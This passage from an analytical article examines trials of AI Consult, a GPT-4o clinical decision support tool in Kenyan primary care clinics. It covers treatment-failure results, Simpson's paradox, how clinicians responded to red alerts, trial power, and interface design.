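The results for specific conditions are less encouraging. Reviewers thought that officers with the tool recorded better diagnoses, but these officers didn't find more cases of high blood pressure or childhood malnutrition, and they didn't use antibiotics or malaria drugs more appropriately. Some of these groups were small (the antibiotic result rests on 315 patients with fever), and the tool may have helped mainly with other conditions. But the results would look much the same if the tool had improved the notes more than the care.

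The model cost about 4 US cents per patient, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. That comparison wasn't part of the original plan, and it leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the software.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The raw treatment failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult (2.2% compared with 2.0%), but the adjusted odds of failure were lower (odds ratio 0.77). Michigan Public reports the adjusted result as a 23% decrease that wasn't statistically significant, while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives only the raw percentages.

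Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but the most likely reason is that the share of patients who saw an officer with the tool differed between clinics. They randomised officers, not patients, and officers work at different clinics and see different numbers of patients. At Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics where most patients saw an officer with the tool, the raw total will make the tool look bad.

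Here is an illustration with two invented clinics. The first has sicker patients, and more of its officers have the tool.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 failures in 1,000 patients (3%) | 16 failures in 400 patients (4%) |
| Clinic B | 3 failures in 400 patients (0.75%) | 10 failures in 1,000 patients (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 failures in 1,400 patients (2.4%) | 26 failures in 1,400 patients (1.9%) |

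The tool cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with it, an example of Simpson's paradox. The trial's model allows for differences between clinics, so it comes closer to comparing patients at the same clinic. It also allows for differences between officers. There were only 196 failures, so one busy officer whose patients did badly could otherwise noticeably affect the total.

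The adjusted figure is the better estimate of the tool's effect, but it is very imprecise, with an interval from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, the researchers estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

They also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. Most clinics had too few failures to judge on their own, so the statistical model draws each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The agreement among the 14 clinics is therefore weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be.

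### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The trial's reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%, and neutral in the rest. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

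Officers rejected the advice completely in 232 cases, so complete rejection can account for only part of the 716 unjustified decisions. They followed it completely in 195 cases and partly in 573. Even if every decision to reject or follow the advice completely was unjustified, another 289 unjustified decisions must have come from the cases in which officers followed part of it. So in at least half of those 573 cases, the officer had read the alert and acted on it, but not in a way that satisfied the reviewers. An officer might, for example, add the missing diagnosis but not order the test to confirm it.

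The reviewers may have been too strict. They worked from records, while the officer had the patient in the room and knew whether the patient could afford another test. Seeing the model's advice could also have influenced the reviewers' judgment. The 2025 study provides a rough check, because its physicians didn't know about the alerts. They found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with a red diagnosis alert, and a treatment error in 68% of those that ended with a red treatment alert. When the last check was green, the figures were 21% and 34%. Errors were clearly more common after red alerts, but the physicians found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits that ended with a red diagnosis alert.

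Njeri's experience suggests another reason officers follow advice only in part. She told Michigan Public that the recommendations were seldom wrong but helpful only about half the time. An appropriate alert can still cover something the officer has already considered. Officers who often see such alerts may read the next one less carefully.

Formally, the officers have all the control that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires for human oversight. They can disregard any recommendation, and they decide what happens to the patient. Yet the reviewers thought the officers used this freedom badly in most of the cases examined. User control protects patients from the model's mistakes, but it also lets clinicians' own mistakes stand when the model is right. Because the advice is appropriate 92% of the time, the second situation will be much more common.

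Penda could ask officers for a reason when they reject an alert, such as "test not available", "patient refused" or "I disagree". It could then distinguish a supply problem from a disagreement, which it can't do from the left-in-red rate. The reasons would have to be quick to enter, or officers would start accepting advice just to avoid the question. Asking for reasons would be better than forcing officers to comply, because about one red alert in 24 contained bad advice, and the officer may be the only person who can notice.

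Control also depends on the alert reaching the clinician. During the first weeks of the 2025 study, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after a visit in which the model had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and a reassessment. Alerts weren't appearing reliably then, and Korom and colleagues couldn't establish whether the clinician had seen them. In the other group, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the model had produced red alerts in shadow mode, which recorded alerts without displaying them.

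### Why better notes may not have helped patients

The simplest explanation is that the trial was too small. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, and a tool that gives advice would have to be very effective to halve failures. On the same assumptions, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take roughly 35,000 patients. Deaths and hospital stays are rarer, and the researchers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in them. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

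Agweyu and colleagues also say that failures were less common than expected, but the control group's failure rate was 2%, as their plan had assumed. Their unrealistic assumption was about the size of the tool's effect.

A larger trial might still show very little effect, because most patients in primary care get better anyway. About 60% of those in the trial had a fever or an infection. Alastair Denniston, who co-wrote the trial paper, says in the University of Birmingham's announcement that many common conditions clear up without much treatment. If 98 out of 100 patients would recover whatever the clinician decided, better decisions could help only the other two recover.

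Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear. Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high, and she heard a murmur that turned out to be caused by a congenital heart defect. Without the alert, she says, she would have diagnosed a cold and sent him home. The cold would probably have cleared up within two weeks, so a trial like this one could easily have counted the visit as a success whether or not she had found the defect.

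The comparison between the groups may also have been too weak. Penda already audited its clinicians' work and gave them feedback, which left less room for improvement. Officers in the same clinic could share what they had learned. Many in the control group had probably used AI Consult, since the first version had been available to everyone and half of Penda's clinicians had the second until four days before the trial began. In the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests that they learned from it. Control clinicians who had learned from it before the trial would have kept those lessons after losing access.

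The better notes may mostly reflect better writing. The trial can't rule this out because its reviewers saw only what the officer recorded, not the patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* describes a study in two Nigerian clinics that avoids this problem. Health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after seeing a language model's feedback. Physicians at the clinic then examined and treated the same patients and compared the two plans without knowing which was which. Because they had examined the patients, they could tell a better plan from a better description of the same plan. Laboratory tests also showed whether patients had certain common illnesses.

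These explanations aren't equally likely. The trial's size alone is enough to explain why a modest benefit wouldn't be statistically significant. The result is good evidence against a large effect on short-term outcomes, but it doesn't show that the tool is ineffective. A clinic network's case for using AI Consult currently rests on better records, probably somewhat better decisions and a low price. Penda can't yet claim that its patients recover more often because of the tool.

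### The model and the way it reaches the clinician

Both studies tested AI Consult as a package of GPT-4o, the prompt, the timing of the checks, the colours and the pop-ups, along with coaching in the 2025 study. Shadow mode separates the effect of displaying the advice from that of generating it. But neither study randomly assigned clinicians to receive the same advice in different ways, so designers of similar tools can't tell from these studies whether three colours work better than two, or whether the reasons in the alerts help clinicians recognise bad advice.

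Comparing the two versions doesn't settle this either, because the prompt changed along with the interface. Within the 2025 study, the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first weeks to 13% after the coaching started. The underlying model stayed the same, so the difference must be due to something else or to chance. But Penda had also made the system faster and more reliable in the meantime, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the coaching.

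OpenAI concludes that the model's performance is no longer the limiting factor. The ratings of the red alerts partly support this, even for a model that is now old, but they cover only the problems that the model flagged. In three of the safety reports from the 2025 study, the tool failed to suggest a safer course, including one in which a pregnant patient received a drug that is unsafe in the first trimester. A newer model might miss fewer of these problems, but its advice would still have to reach a clinician who has several more patients to see that hour.

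A trial of the interface would be much easier to run than another trial of patient outcomes. Penda could give all its clinicians the same model and randomly vary how the advice appears, for example as a pop-up, a bell or a short list at the end of the visit. Reviewing 2,000 visits was enough to detect the improvement in notes, so this trial wouldn't need 139,000 patients. Smaller differences between displays would take more visits to detect, but Penda has over 1,000 a day.
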